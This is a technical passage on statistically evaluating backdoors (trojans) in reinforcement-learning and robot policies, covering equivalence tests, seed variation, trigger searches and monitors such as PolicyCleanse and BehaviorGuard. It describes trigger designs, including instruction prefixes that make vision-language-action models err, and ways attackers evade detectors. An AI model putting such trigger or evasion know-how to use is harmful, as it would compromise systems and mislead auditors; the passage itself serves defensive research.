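A weaker trigger may also make the trojan's effect easier to separate from natural sensitivity, if it still activates the trojan but disturbs clean policies less. When Xu and colleagues reduced the opacity of their red dot to 30%, the ASR fell only from 95.6% to 86.7%. A test with a faint trigger would show the trojan's effect only for that trigger, so the researcher would still need to report how clean policies respond to the full-strength one.

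### Which measures to report together

For a targeted trojan, one measure should track the target behavior and another should track the harm. Both need values for the standard policy and the trojaned policy, each with and without the trigger, which makes eight numbers.

| Type of trojan | Measure of the change in behaviour | Measure of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen action | Target-action share | Return |
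| A chosen direction of movement | Cosine and number of joints near the target | Return or task success |
| A different task | Success at the attacker's task | Success at the original task |
| A particular kind of mistake | Rate of that exact mistake | Success at the original task |
| Untargeted | Action-distribution distance | Return or task success |

When the attacker wants the robot to carry out a different task, a clean policy will rarely carry out that task by accident. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied trojans that make a robot pick up and place the wrong object, for example a cup instead of a bowl. It lists a target success rate of 0.0% for clean versions of four models on four sets of tasks, compared with an average of 78.2% for the trojaned models. The zeros make natural sensitivity a very poor explanation for the target behaviour, but a clean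 robot could still fail at its original task when the trigger object is in the scene, and only the success rate on the original task would detect that.

Clean policies are more likely to produce the target behaviour by accident when the target is an ordinary mistake. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, object to counting every failure as a successful attack. Their trojans cause specific errors, such as closing the gripper too early, when the instruction begins with a harmless phrase like "From the robot's perspective". They record d, the gripper's position relative to the object or destination when it first closes or opens, and count an episode as a success for the attacker if

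‖d − Δ‖₁ < γ

Here Δ is the attacker's chosen offset and γ is a tolerance. The left side adds up the errors along the three axes. This test is much stricter than counting failures, but Liu and colleagues designed the mistakes to resemble those that robots make naturally, so a clumsy clean policy might occasionally close its gripper in the same place. If Δ is smaller than γ, even a perfectly placed grasp would count. The clean policy's rate under the trigger is therefore essential.

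Untargeted trojans are the hardest to distinguish from fragility, but a damaged targeted trojan can pose the same problem. After one of the repairs in *When the World Lies*, the Reacher controller's success still fell from 81% to 8% under the patch, but its cosine had dropped from 0.95 to 0.40. The paper attributes the remaining failure to the backdoor rather than ordinary sensitivity, because clean models keep most of their performance under the same patch. This is only partly right for Reacher, where a clean controller loses 29 points. That leaves about 44 points of the repaired controller's 73-point loss to explain. The trojan is a likely explanation, but the argument now depends mostly on the loss of success and on how well the clean controllers represent what this one would have been without tampering.

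Action-distribution distance can add some evidence in such cases. If the trigger shifts the suspect's actions by 0.7 but shifts the actions of ten standard policies by only 0.05 to 0.15, the suspect reacts to it unusually, even if every policy loses some return. A large distance could still come from an unlucky training run, so sham triggers matter more here than for a targeted trojan.

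## Testing whether the standard policy performs similarly

Whichever measure a researcher chooses, she has to check the baseline condition with estimates from a limited number of runs. If the standard policy's results don't differ significantly with and without the trigger, the trigger may still have an effect that the test missed because the runs were too few or too variable. The baseline condition therefore needs a different kind of test from the common one, which treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the trigger has no effect.

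### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show similarity

The p-value of a test of difference is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two true averages are equal. A small p-value, by convention below 0.05, is evidence that the averages differ. A large p-value shows only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may also be compatible with a large one.

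In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s, 59 of which claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

In the 2019 Breakout experiment, the standard policy lasted an average of 613 states without the grey square (standard deviation 364) and 723 with it (standard deviation 371). Kiourti and colleagues don't say how many runs they averaged. The table shows what these figures would imply for three possible numbers of runs. It assumes independent runs and a normal approximation, which is rough for ten runs.

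| Runs in each environment | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for the change (states) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | −160 to 380 |
| 30 | 0.25 | −46 to 266 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 25 to 195 |

With ten runs, a researcher would find no significant difference, even though the square might shorten the policy's survival by 160 states or lengthen it by 380. With 100 runs, the same averages would differ significantly. If a non-significant difference counted as similarity, the smallest experiment would be the most likely to pass. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to projects that count two non-significant results as a successful replication, because small enough samples can nearly always produce them.

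### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the trigger has a large effect, and checks whether the data rule this out. Let Δ be the change in the standard policy's return when the trigger appears:

Δ = J(π, E′) − J(π, E)

The baseline condition requires Δ to lie between −ε2 and ε2. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to show this with two one-sided tests. One tries to reject the hypothesis that the trigger lowers the return by ε2 or more (Δ ≤ −ε2), and the other tries to reject the hypothesis that it raises the return by ε2 or more (Δ ≥ ε2). The test statistics are

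t_L = (Δ̂ + ε2) / SE

t_U = (Δ̂ − ε2) / SE

where Δ̂ is the observed change and SE is its standard error. For n runs without the trigger and n′ with it, and standard deviations s and s′, SE = √(s²/n + s′²/n′). At the usual 5% level and with many runs, the researcher can claim equivalence if t_L is above 1.645 and t_U is below −1.645. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval for the change to lie between −ε2 and ε2. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

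Suppose the Breakout averages come from 100 runs each and ε2 is 20% of the policy's normal survival, or 123 states. The standard error is 52 states, so t_L is (110 + 123)/52 = 4.5 and t_U is (110 − 123)/52 = −0.25. The data rule out a loss of 123 states but not a gain of 123, so they don't show equivalence. If the averages stayed the same, bringing the upper end of the interval below 123 would take more than 4,000 runs in each environment.

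A researcher who cares only about harm can drop the upper limit and keep the test against Δ ≤ −ε2. This is a non-inferiority test, and the Breakout policy passes it because the lower end of its interval is 25, far above −123. Passing supports the claim that the square doesn't make an ordinary policy lose the ball, but not the stronger claim that an ordinary policy doesn't react to the square, which the absolute value in the baseline condition requires. The researcher should choose between these claims before seeing the results. Otherwise, she could switch to the easier test after learning that the policy happened to improve.

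### Choosing ε2 and the number of runs

The result depends heavily on ε2. With a margin of 200 states instead of 123, the same 100 runs would show equivalence. Anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin just wide enough to get that result. For this reason, *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a guide to drug trials, says researchers should specify and justify the margin in advance.

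There is no universal rule for the size of the margin. Tomek and colleagues recommend starting from the smallest effect that would matter, given what people will do with the result. They cite the convention for generic drugs, where the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average levels must fall between 0.80 and 1.25. Nothing about Breakout makes 20% the right margin, although it resembles the lower limit of that convention.

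For trojans, a better starting point is the size of the effect that the researcher wants to attribute to the tampering. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes a similar method that US drug regulators use for non-inferiority trials. They take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval as a cautious estimate of the existing drug's benefit over a placebo, then choose a margin that preserves a stated share of that estimate, typically at least half.

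To apply this to a trojan, let L be a cautious estimate of how much return the trojaned policy loses under the trigger, and let f be the share of L that the researcher wants to attribute to the tampering. She can then set

ε2 = (1 − f) · L

If the standard policy loses less than ε2, then D, the trojaned policy's loss minus the standard policy's, is at least f · L. In Breakout, the policy with the strong targeted trojan lost 636 states. With 100 runs in each environment, L, the lower end of the 95% interval for this loss, would be about 543. ε2 is then 272 states if at least half of the loss must be due to the tampering (f = 0.5), and 109 if at least 80% must be (f = 0.8). The standard policy would pass the full equivalence test with the wider margin but only the non-inferiority test with the narrower one. A real study should take L from an earlier experiment, so that the results under test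 don't influence the margin.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This would be a poor choice for the baseline condition, because a small experiment would have a wide margin. With ten Breakout runs in each environment, ε2 would be about 480 states, or nearly 80% of the policy's normal survival.

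It makes more sense to choose the margin first and then work out how many runs it needs. If the true change is zero, the number in each environment is approximately

n = 2(z_α + z_{β/2})² σ² / ε2²

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single run, α is the accepted chance of wrongly claiming equivalence, and β is the accepted chance of failing to show it. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 and 1.282 for α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. With σ = 367.5 and ε2 = 123, the formula gives about 153 runs in each environment for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. A non-inferiority test alone would need about 110 runs in each environment.

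The formula needs an estimate of the standard deviation, σ, which a small pilot experiment often underestimates. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) includes an example for a test of difference in which the correct σ gives a sample size of 17 runs per group, but a plausible underestimate from five pilot runs gives only seven. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a larger final sample than the formula prescribes.

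### A thousand episodes of one policy

Even 153 runs in each environment would establish only whether one standard policy performs similarly across them, and a standard policy trained with another seed could react differently.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten policies to control a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the results into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Colas and colleagues got a similar result with another algorithm (p = 0.031).

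Some ways of dividing ten runs will produce a large difference by chance, but these two examples don't show how often. Colas and colleagues estimated the rate of false differences by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, found a false difference slightly more than the intended 5% of the time. A test based on bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed results, did so about 10% of the time.

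More episodes don't remove the variation between training seeds. Suppose the true change Δ varies between standard policies with a standard deviation of τ. If a researcher tests K policies for m episodes each in both environments, the standard error of the average change is

SE = √( τ²/K + 2σ²/(K·m) )

Suppose τ is 80 states (an invented figure) and σ is 367.5, as in Breakout. Running one policy for a thousand episodes in each environment gives a standard error of 82 states. Running ten policies for a hundred episodes each in each environment takes the same total number of episodes and gives a standard error of 30. More episodes of the single policy could never bring the standard error below 80, and the researcher couldn't estimate τ from one policy.

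The policies also have to be trained with different seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), which trained a simulated robot to hover, the learning curves of five runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds varied considerably. Five policies trained with the same seed would therefore count as one.

The simplest correct analysis treats each policy's change as one observation. The 90% interval for the average change is the mean ± t·s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of the K changes and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With five policies, the interval extends 0.95·s on each side, so even if the average change is zero, s has to be below about 1.05·ε2 for the test to pass. With three policies, the interval extends 1.7·s on each side.

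Suppose five standard policies change by −3, −8, 2, −5 and −1 points under a trigger. The average is −3 and the interval runs from −6.6 to 0.6, so the policies pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. If the last policy had lost 21 points instead of 1, the average would be −7 and the interval would run from −15.2 to 1.2. The change still wouldn't be significant, but the policies would no longer pass the equivalence test.

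Papers disagree on whether to use bootstrap intervals instead. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends them by default because they make fewer assumptions about the data, but warns that they generally need more data to be tight. Colas and colleagues advise against them with fewer than 20 runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) makes better use of small samples by combining results across many tasks, but its intervals are still too narrow with three runs per task. For five or ten policies on a single task, the t interval is safer because it widens for small samples.

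Results don't always vary much between seeds. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, fine-tuned robot policies with three seeds and tested each on 4,797 trials with moved cameras. Policies trained with their comparison method succeeded 79.5%, 80.7% and 79.2% of the time. These rates may be close because all three policies started from the same pretrained model. If so, they are little evidence of how much results would vary with different pretraining.

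Their proposed method did better by 7.4, 6.9 and 8.0 points with the same three seeds. They resampled the 1,599 test tasks to get a 95% interval of 6.5 to 8.3 points for the average improvement. Treating the three improvements as the observations gives 6.1 to 8.8. The intervals are similar here, but resampling only the tasks could make the interval misleadingly narrow when training is less stable.

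A few standard policies can also be sensitive to the trigger even when the average change is small. If the changes were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a τ of 80 states, about 6% of standard policies would lose more than 123 states under the trigger.

### Running the same episodes with and without the trigger

Part of the noise comes from comparing easy episodes in one environment with hard ones in the other. A researcher can avoid this by running each episode twice from the same starting state, once without the trigger and once with it. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairing, with ordinary changes to a simulated kitchen in place of a trigger. It tested one robot policy, GR00T N1.5, on four tasks with 20 episodes each. Both runs of an episode had the same scene, instruction and random seed for the policy.

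| Change | Successes out of 80, before → after | Success to failure | Failure to success | Change in success, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights dimmed to 80% | 59 → 58 | 7 | 6 | −1.3 (−10.0 to 7.5) |
| Camera turned by up to 2° | 59 → 59 | 4 | 4 | 0.0 (−7.5 to 6.3) |
| Camera turned by up to 6° | 59 → 44 | 21 | 6 | −18.8 (−31.3 to −6.3) |

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap. Each pair of runs scores −1 if a success becomes a failure, 1 if a failure becomes a success, and 0 if the outcome stays the same. The bootstrap draws 80 pairs at random from the original 80, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. An equivalence test at the 5% level would use the middle 90%. The bootstrap has to resample whole pairs, because resampling the two sets separately would lose the benefit of matching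 them.

For the dimmed lights, a normal approximation gives a paired 90% interval of −8.7 to 6.2 points. The interval would be −12.8 to 10.3 points if the same successes had come from unrelated episodes. With an ε2 of 10 points, only the paired interval shows equivalence. Pairing narrowed the interval as much as running 2.4 times as many unrelated episodes would have.

Thirteen of the 80 episodes had a different outcome under the dimmed lights, although the total fell by only one. The policy may not be sensitive to the lighting in all 13, because it chooses its movements partly at random. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that it repeated its actions in the same episode only when they fixed its random seed. Even with the same seed, a slight difference in one image can change a movement, after which the two runs may have little in common.

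If the policy had a 74% chance of success in every episode, whatever the lighting, two independent runs would have different outcomes in 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 38% of episodes, or about 31 of the 80. The real figure is probably lower because some episodes are harder than others, but chance could easily explain the 13 changes, as well as the total of 27 under the larger camera turn. However, 21 of those 27 changes were from success to failure, which is evidence of a real effect. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time.

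To learn how many changes are due to chance, the researcher has to run the clean episodes more than once. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't report how often the outcome changed between clean runs. Repeating a clean episode with the same seed should reproduce it, so the repeat needs a new seed, and for a fair comparison the run with the trigger should have one too. Alternatively, she could keep the seed and make a negligible change to the image, such as brightening one pixel by one level. If 12 outcomes changed between clean runs, 13 changes under a trigger wouldn't indicate sensitivity.

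### Testing many candidate triggers

A researcher looking for a trigger that meets the baseline condition may try many patterns. Each equivalence test has up to a 5% chance of passing a pattern that changes the return by exactly ε2. If she tries 20 such patterns in independent tests, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

For multiple comparisons, Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 patterns, each has to pass at the 0.25% level, which raises the required number of Breakout runs from 153 to about 300 in each environment. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, avoids this correction as inefficient and reallocates the allowed risk of error between hypotheses as testing proceeds. For a single trigger, it is simpler to choose the trigger using one set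 of standard policies and then test it once, at the ordinary 5% level, on policies from new seeds.

The claim that all 20 patterns are harmless needs no correction for multiple testing, because every pattern has to pass. The two one-sided tests can each use the full 5% for the same reason. But requiring every pattern to pass reduces power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless pattern, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time. One failure among 20 tests is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is harmful.

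Checking a single trigger repeatedly causes a similar problem. A researcher who adds ten runs at a time and stops as soon as the equivalence test passes will accept too many harmful triggers. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a sequential procedure for comparing robot policies as results come in, using detailed scores as well as success and failure. The procedure is designed to find which policy is better, so it would need adapting to test for equivalence.

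### Unfinished runs and rare failures

Also, time to failure cannot be measured in runs that end before the policy fails, either because the game finishes or because the researcher stops it at a time limit. Kiourti and colleagues give no rule for runs in which the policy never loses a life.

Leaving out the unfinished runs can hide a real effect. Suppose each run stops at 1,000 states. Without the trigger, six of ten runs fail after 500 states on average and four reach the limit. With the trigger, nine fail after 500 states on average and one reaches the limit. The failed runs average 500 states in both environments, but the trigger has made failure more common. Counting the unfinished runs as 1,000 states gives an average of 700 without the trigger and 550 with it. These averages measure survival up to 1,000 states and are comparable as long as every run has the same limit.

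The limit may vary between runs, for example if the trigger appears at a random moment in a game of fixed length. The Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics handles this case. It estimates the probability of surviving beyond time t as

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product covers each time up to t at which a run failed. dᵢ is the number of runs that failed at that time, and nᵢ is the number still in progress just before it. An unfinished run counts in nᵢ until it stops. The method assumes that runs don't stop early for reasons related to how close the policy is to failing.

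Even with complete data, an average can hide large losses in particular situations. When Wang, Liu and colleagues shifted the robot's starting position by a few centimetres and turned it by a few degrees, its average success rate across four tasks fell by 7.5 percentage points, which was not significant. In one task, rinsing a sink, the rate fell by 25 points, or five of 20 episodes, though such a small sample could exaggerate the loss.

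The same can happen within a task. Suppose a trigger has no effect on a standard policy in 98% of states but makes it crash in the other 2%. The policy's success rate falls by only 2 points, so it meets the baseline condition with an ε2 of 5 points. If a suspect policy then crashes in one of those states, natural sensitivity fully explains the crash, even though the baseline condition holds on average. An attacker who can choose when to show the trigger could also wait for such a state and crash a standard policy.

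The best check is to start the standard policies from the same states in which the suspect policy failed and show them the trigger there. Random testing is much less efficient for finding rare failures. To be 95% confident that a trigger makes a policy fail in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes, a researcher needs about 3,000 triggered episodes with no failures.

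## Judging a policy when the trigger is unknown

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't test it on the reference policies, so he has to look for one, usually by searching for anything that makes the suspect policy fail. A successful search is weak evidence of a trojan on its own, because optimised perturbations and specially trained opponents also defeat many untampered policies.

### Running the same search on clean policies

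The baseline condition compares the effects of one trigger on two policies. When the trigger comes from a search, the auditor should instead run the same search, with the same effort, on clean policies and compare the results.

Testing the pattern an auditor found on clean policies is useful but not sufficient. In an invented example, a search finds a pattern that lowers the suspect's score by 70 points and the scores of five clean policies by only 5 points each. D is 65, which looks like strong evidence of a trojan. The auditor then runs a new search on each clean policy and finds other patterns, which lower their scores by 60, 66, 71, 75 and 78 points. All six policies are vulnerable to some pattern, and the suspect's is not unusually harmful.

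To make this comparison precise, let L(π) be the return that a policy π loses under the worst pattern the search finds for it:

L(π) = J(π, E) − J(π, E′_π)

Here E′_π is the environment with that pattern. If the auditor has K clean policies and r of them lose at least as much as the suspect, then

p = (r + 1) / (K + 1)

is the chance that an untampered policy from the same kind of training would rank as high as the suspect. In the example, r is 3 and p is 4/6, or 67%. To get p down to 5%, he needs at least 19 clean policies, none of which loses as much as the suspect.

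The auditor has to search the suspect and the reference policies equally hard, because a longer search is more likely to find a pattern that breaks a policy. If one pattern in 1,000 happens to break a clean policy, trying 100 independent patterns will find one about 10% of the time, and trying 1,000 will find one about 63% of the time. An auditor who spends a week on the suspect and an hour on each reference could easily mistake a normal policy for a trojaned one.

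### An opponent trained to find the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* is an early method for two-player games in which the trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves, as in *BACKDOORL*. The auditor can play against the suspect and see its rewards, but knows nothing about its training. He keeps the suspect fixed and trains a new opponent to make it fail:

1. The opponent plays for a set number of steps, 40 against ant-shaped robots and 10 against humanoids. At each step, it earns the negative of the suspect's reward.
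2. The opponent then stands still for 50 steps while the suspect carries on.
3. The method adds up the suspect's losses over the 50 steps. If the total passes a threshold, the opponent earns a bonus of 1,000, and otherwise it pays a penalty of 1,000. It then updates its behaviour and plays again.
4. The auditor repeats the whole search with different environment seeds, because the starting positions affect whether a trojan activates. He flags the suspect if at least one seed yields a trigger.

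The wait is necessary because a trojaned policy takes time to fail. Its accumulated reward clearly differs from a clean policy's only after about 40 steps. The wait probably also prevents some false alarms, since an opponent that is standing still can no longer win by playing well.

For the ants, the threshold comes from 500 runs of the suspect against a motionless opponent. If R is the list of losses in those runs, the threshold is

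T = median(R) + 4 · 1.4826 · median(|R − median(R)|)

The last median measures the spread of the losses, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A sequence of moves therefore counts as a trigger if the loss that follows is about four standard deviations above the typical loss. For the humanoids, a sequence counts as a trigger if the suspect falls over.

*PolicyCleanse* tested 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents in each of four settings: a race between ants, a race between humanoids, humanoid sumo, and You Shall Not Pass, where a runner has to get past a blocker. It found triggers for all the trojaned agents and none for the clean ones. The search succeeded on at least 11.6% of seeds for trojaned ants and 36.6% for trojaned humanoids.

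In one test, three seeds were enough to catch every trojaned agent. But if a trojan responds on only 11.6% of seeds, the auditor needs about 25 independent seeds for a 95% chance of finding it. More seeds also give a clean policy more chances to fail. A clean policy that fails on 1% of seeds would be flagged 3% of the time with three seeds and 22% of the time with 25, so the auditor needs to test the clean policies on the same number of seeds as the suspect.

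Finding no false alarms among 50 clean agents is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate in each setting could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). Pooling the four settings lowers this limit to 1.5%, provided the clean agents are typical of those an auditor will meet.

### Whether the search finds trojans or ordinary weaknesses

*PolicyCleanse* gives two reasons for thinking that the triggers it finds are not "natural trojans", meaning weaknesses that the agents would have had without an inserted trojan. Its search finds no triggers in clean agents, and in a plot of the moves, most of the triggers it finds lie close to the real ones and far from ordinary play.

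The second reason is weaker. Moves that exploit an ordinary weakness would also look unlike ordinary play, so only the closeness to the real trigger suggests a trojan. In the ant race, the real trigger lies on the boundary between ordinary moves and the triggers the search found. An auditor can't make this comparison, because they don't know the real trigger.

The first reason is the clean comparison that the auditor needs. It seems to conflict with the results of Gleave and colleagues, whose adversarial blocker usually beat an untampered runner, but that blocker could act throughout the game, whereas the opponent in *PolicyCleanse* has ten steps to make a humanoid fall within the next 50. The results are compatible if clean humanoids can recover from a short burst of strange moves but not from a strange opponent that keeps going.

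Sumo is a harder case for the argument, because one untampered victim usually fell when it tackled Gleave and colleagues' kneeling opponent. An opponent that knelt within ten steps and then stayed still could make that victim fall during the waiting phase, and the method would report a trigger. The search found no such opponent for the clean agents, perhaps because ten steps are too few or because it didn't run long enough. If each of its 2,500 training iterations is one run of 60 steps, the opponent had only 150,000 steps of practice. The clean results therefore show only that this search, with this budget, did not break these clean agents, and clean agents may still have such weaknesses.

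The clean agents were also poor matches for the trojaned ones. All the trojaned agents used networks with memory, while the clean agents had memory only in sumo. A policy with memory can stay in a bad internal state after the opponent stops moving, and the waiting phase is meant to detect this. The clean agents were trained by reinforcement learning, whereas the trojaned ones learned to imitate a mixture of a winning policy and a failing one. Imitation by itself can leave an agent fragile. A better reference would be an agent with memory that learned to imitate only the winning policy.

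In sumo, where the networks did match, the trojaned agents often fell even when the searching opponent had not yet learned anything, which is some evidence of this fragility. *PolicyCleanse* suggests that they had overfitted to the normal opponent's moves. If so, the search could flag them correctly without finding their triggers, and it might also flag an untampered agent that had overfitted in the same way.

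A policy may still contain a trojan even if a search for the trigger finds nothing. An attacker who knew about the search method could avoid detection in all four settings by making the trojan cause failure more slowly, although this made the attack at least 19.6% less effective. In *PolicyGuard*'s tests, *PolicyCleanse* did no better than guessing when the trojan was a hard-coded switch. This kind of search improves its moves step by step, so it works best when the trojan reacts a little to moves that are close to the trigger. If the trojan reacts only to the exact trigger, the search gets no feedback to guide those improvements.

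### A search that needs no training

Three defences from 2026 use different definitions of normal behaviour, and they checked for false alarms in different ways.

| Method | What it takes as normal | How it checked for false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Plan2Cleanse* | Ants: typical losses against 500 random sequences of moves. Humanoids: staying upright | Full search on clean policies |
| *BehaviorGuard* | The usual probability of each action in clean runs | Episodes without a trigger |
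| *PolicyGuard* | States and actions recorded in a clean environment | Individual steps by clean policies |

None of these checks measures how many clean policies raise an alarm after a harmless change, such as new colours or an unfamiliar opponent. The false-alarm rates therefore apply only to familiar environments.

Like *PolicyCleanse*, *Plan2Cleanse* searches for triggers, but it does so without training an opponent. It builds a tree of possible moves, simulates how the suspect responds to each, and explores further from the moves that most hurt the suspect's performance. It sometimes tries a random move and otherwise tries a variation on the best move so far. It found triggers on 94.6% of seeds for trojaned ants and 99.7% for trojaned humanoids, compared with 59.5% and 60.9% for *PolicyCleanse* with the same number of episodes.

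Random moves found a "trigger" on only 3% of seeds for the humanoids, but on 58.6% for the ants, almost as often as *PolicyCleanse*. *Plan2Cleanse* suggests that ants have a more limited range of movement, so random moves often set off the trojan by accident. Alternatively, the threshold may be too easy to reach. With up to 1,000 random sequences per seed, 58.6% of seeds would produce a trigger even if only one sequence in about 1,100 crossed the threshold by chance. If the losses followed a normal distribution, a threshold of four standard deviations would produce a false trigger on only about 3% of seeds. But the losses of a robot that occasionally stumbles may include extreme values much more often than a normal distribution would.

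The check on clean policies favours the first explanation, since the full search found no valid triggers in any environment. But *Plan2Cleanse* doesn't report how many clean policies it searched, so this result gives no upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Its other control, "Normal", is a trojaned policy run without a trigger. It shows that the trojaned policy doesn't fail spontaneously, but not whether the search would make a clean policy fail.

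For Atari games, *Plan2Cleanse* looks for a small patch on the screen. It divides the screen into 49 cells and paints over one cell at a time. If only one of the 49 cells changes the policy's action when painted over, that frame counts as a vote for that cell. The table shows the results for four trojaned policies and for a clean policy that also had a trigger on its screen. Each test used 1,000 frames.

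| Policy and trigger pattern | Frames that gave a vote | Votes for the trigger's cell | Share of votes | Share of all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned, equals sign | 62 | 44 | 71% | 4.4% |
| Trojaned, cross | 50 | 35 | 70% | 3.5% |
| Trojaned, checkerboard | 64 | 60 | 94% | 6.0% |
| Trojaned, square | 15 | 14 | 93% | 1.4% |
| Clean, trigger shown | 18 | 9 | 50% | 0.9% |

The last row, a matched trigger control, shows some natural sensitivity. Half of the clean policy's votes went to the cell with the trigger. The method's stated rule is to accept a patch if one cell gets more votes than any other, so the clean policy would have failed the test unless the other nine votes all went to a single cell. *Plan2Cleanse* still concludes that the clean policy shows no consistent trigger, because the cell got no more than half of the votes and less than 1% of all frames. But the policy with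 the square trojan scored only 1.4% on the second measure, and a difference of five frames could easily be chance. The share of votes separates the policies better, but one clean policy is too few to set a cut-off.

### Monitors that look for unusual behaviour

An auditor may have no clean policies to search and no way to train any. *BehaviorGuard* and *PolicyGuard* avoid the search by monitoring the policy while it runs and flagging behaviour that looks unusual.

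*BehaviorGuard* first records the average probability μₖ of each action k in clean runs, and its standard deviation σₖ. At each later step, it calculates a drift score from the current probabilities pₖ:

drift = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

The full formula adds a tiny constant to σₖ to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a policy has four actions, each with an average probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its drift score then averages 2 in ordinary play. If the policy gives one action a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.20, the score rises to ½(9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 6.

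A trigger could cause this shift, but so could a new level where moving left is more often the right choice. The score measures only how far the behaviour has moved from the recorded average. *BehaviorGuard* states that its method may need recalibrating for a new opponent or an updated policy.

To judge a whole run, *BehaviorGuard* combines the average drift with the share of steps that have rare drift scores. It sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the combined score on clean runs, so about 5% of similar clean runs will raise an alarm. In three competitive games, a stricter threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 88 to 92% of triggered episodes. These figures come from 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per game, which is plenty to estimate the false-alarm rate in those games but not in new environments.

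The source of the clean runs also matters. *BehaviorGuard* reports that trojaned policies have slightly unusual action probabilities even when no trigger is present. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the suspect with a clean policy. If the baseline comes from the suspect itself, it already includes the unusual probabilities, and the auditor has to wait for the trigger to appear.

*PolicyGuard* scores individual steps. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that measures its own uncertainty, to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. The uncertainty is higher for combinations of states and actions unlike the recorded ones, so the method treats high uncertainty as a sign of a trojan. To score a step before the episode ends, it completes the episode with the endings of recorded ones and averages the results, leaving out the extremes.

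The paper proves that triggered steps have higher uncertainty on average, assuming that they are less similar to the recorded behaviour than ordinary steps are. The proof doesn't depend on tampering, so it would also apply to a clean policy on a screen with new colours, if the new colours took the policy as far from its recorded behaviour as a trigger does.

*PolicyGuard* comes closest to testing a harmless change, by adding random noise to every observation. Its detection scores held up while the noise was weak and fell clearly once the magnitude passed 0.2. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a triggered step gets a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one. If noise raised the uncertainty of every step by the same amount, the AUROC wouldn't change, but every ordinary step might exceed the alarm threshold. The auditor needs to know how many ordinary steps cross a threshold set before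 the noise appeared.

### Detectors calibrated on known policies

Reese and colleagues identified two main ways of detecting trojans in finished models in the IARPA programme, whose evaluators knew which models were trojaned. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the auditor has other models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the trojan, as the searches above do. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

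The best detectors were about 95% accurate on driving policies with shallower networks and 84% accurate on those with deeper ones. Their accuracy may be lower on ordinary policies from other sources, because the evaluators tried to make their clean models robust. Detection methods developed for one type of AI also often fail on another, so good results on image classifiers, for example, are little evidence that a detector will work on policies.

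Calibration doesn't remove the ambiguity between planted and natural triggers. Reese and colleagues found that untampered models can develop "natural trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these like planted triggers. They say this makes the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. If trigger inversion finds such a shortcut, the auditor has learned something about the model's safety but would be wrong to conclude that somebody tampered with it.

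### Why most flagged policies may be clean

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the policies it flags if trojans are rare. Suppose 1% of policies are trojaned, and an auditor's test flags 95% of the trojaned policies and 5% of the clean ones, which happen to be fragile. Out of 10,000 policies, he would get these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
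| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged policies, or 16%, are trojaned. The test is still useful, because a flag raises the probability of a trojan from 1% to 16%, and a policy that passes has only about a 0.05% chance of being trojaned. In general, if a share q of policies are trojaned, the test detects a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, the probability that a flagged policy is trojaned is

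P = q·d / (q·d + (1 − q)·f)

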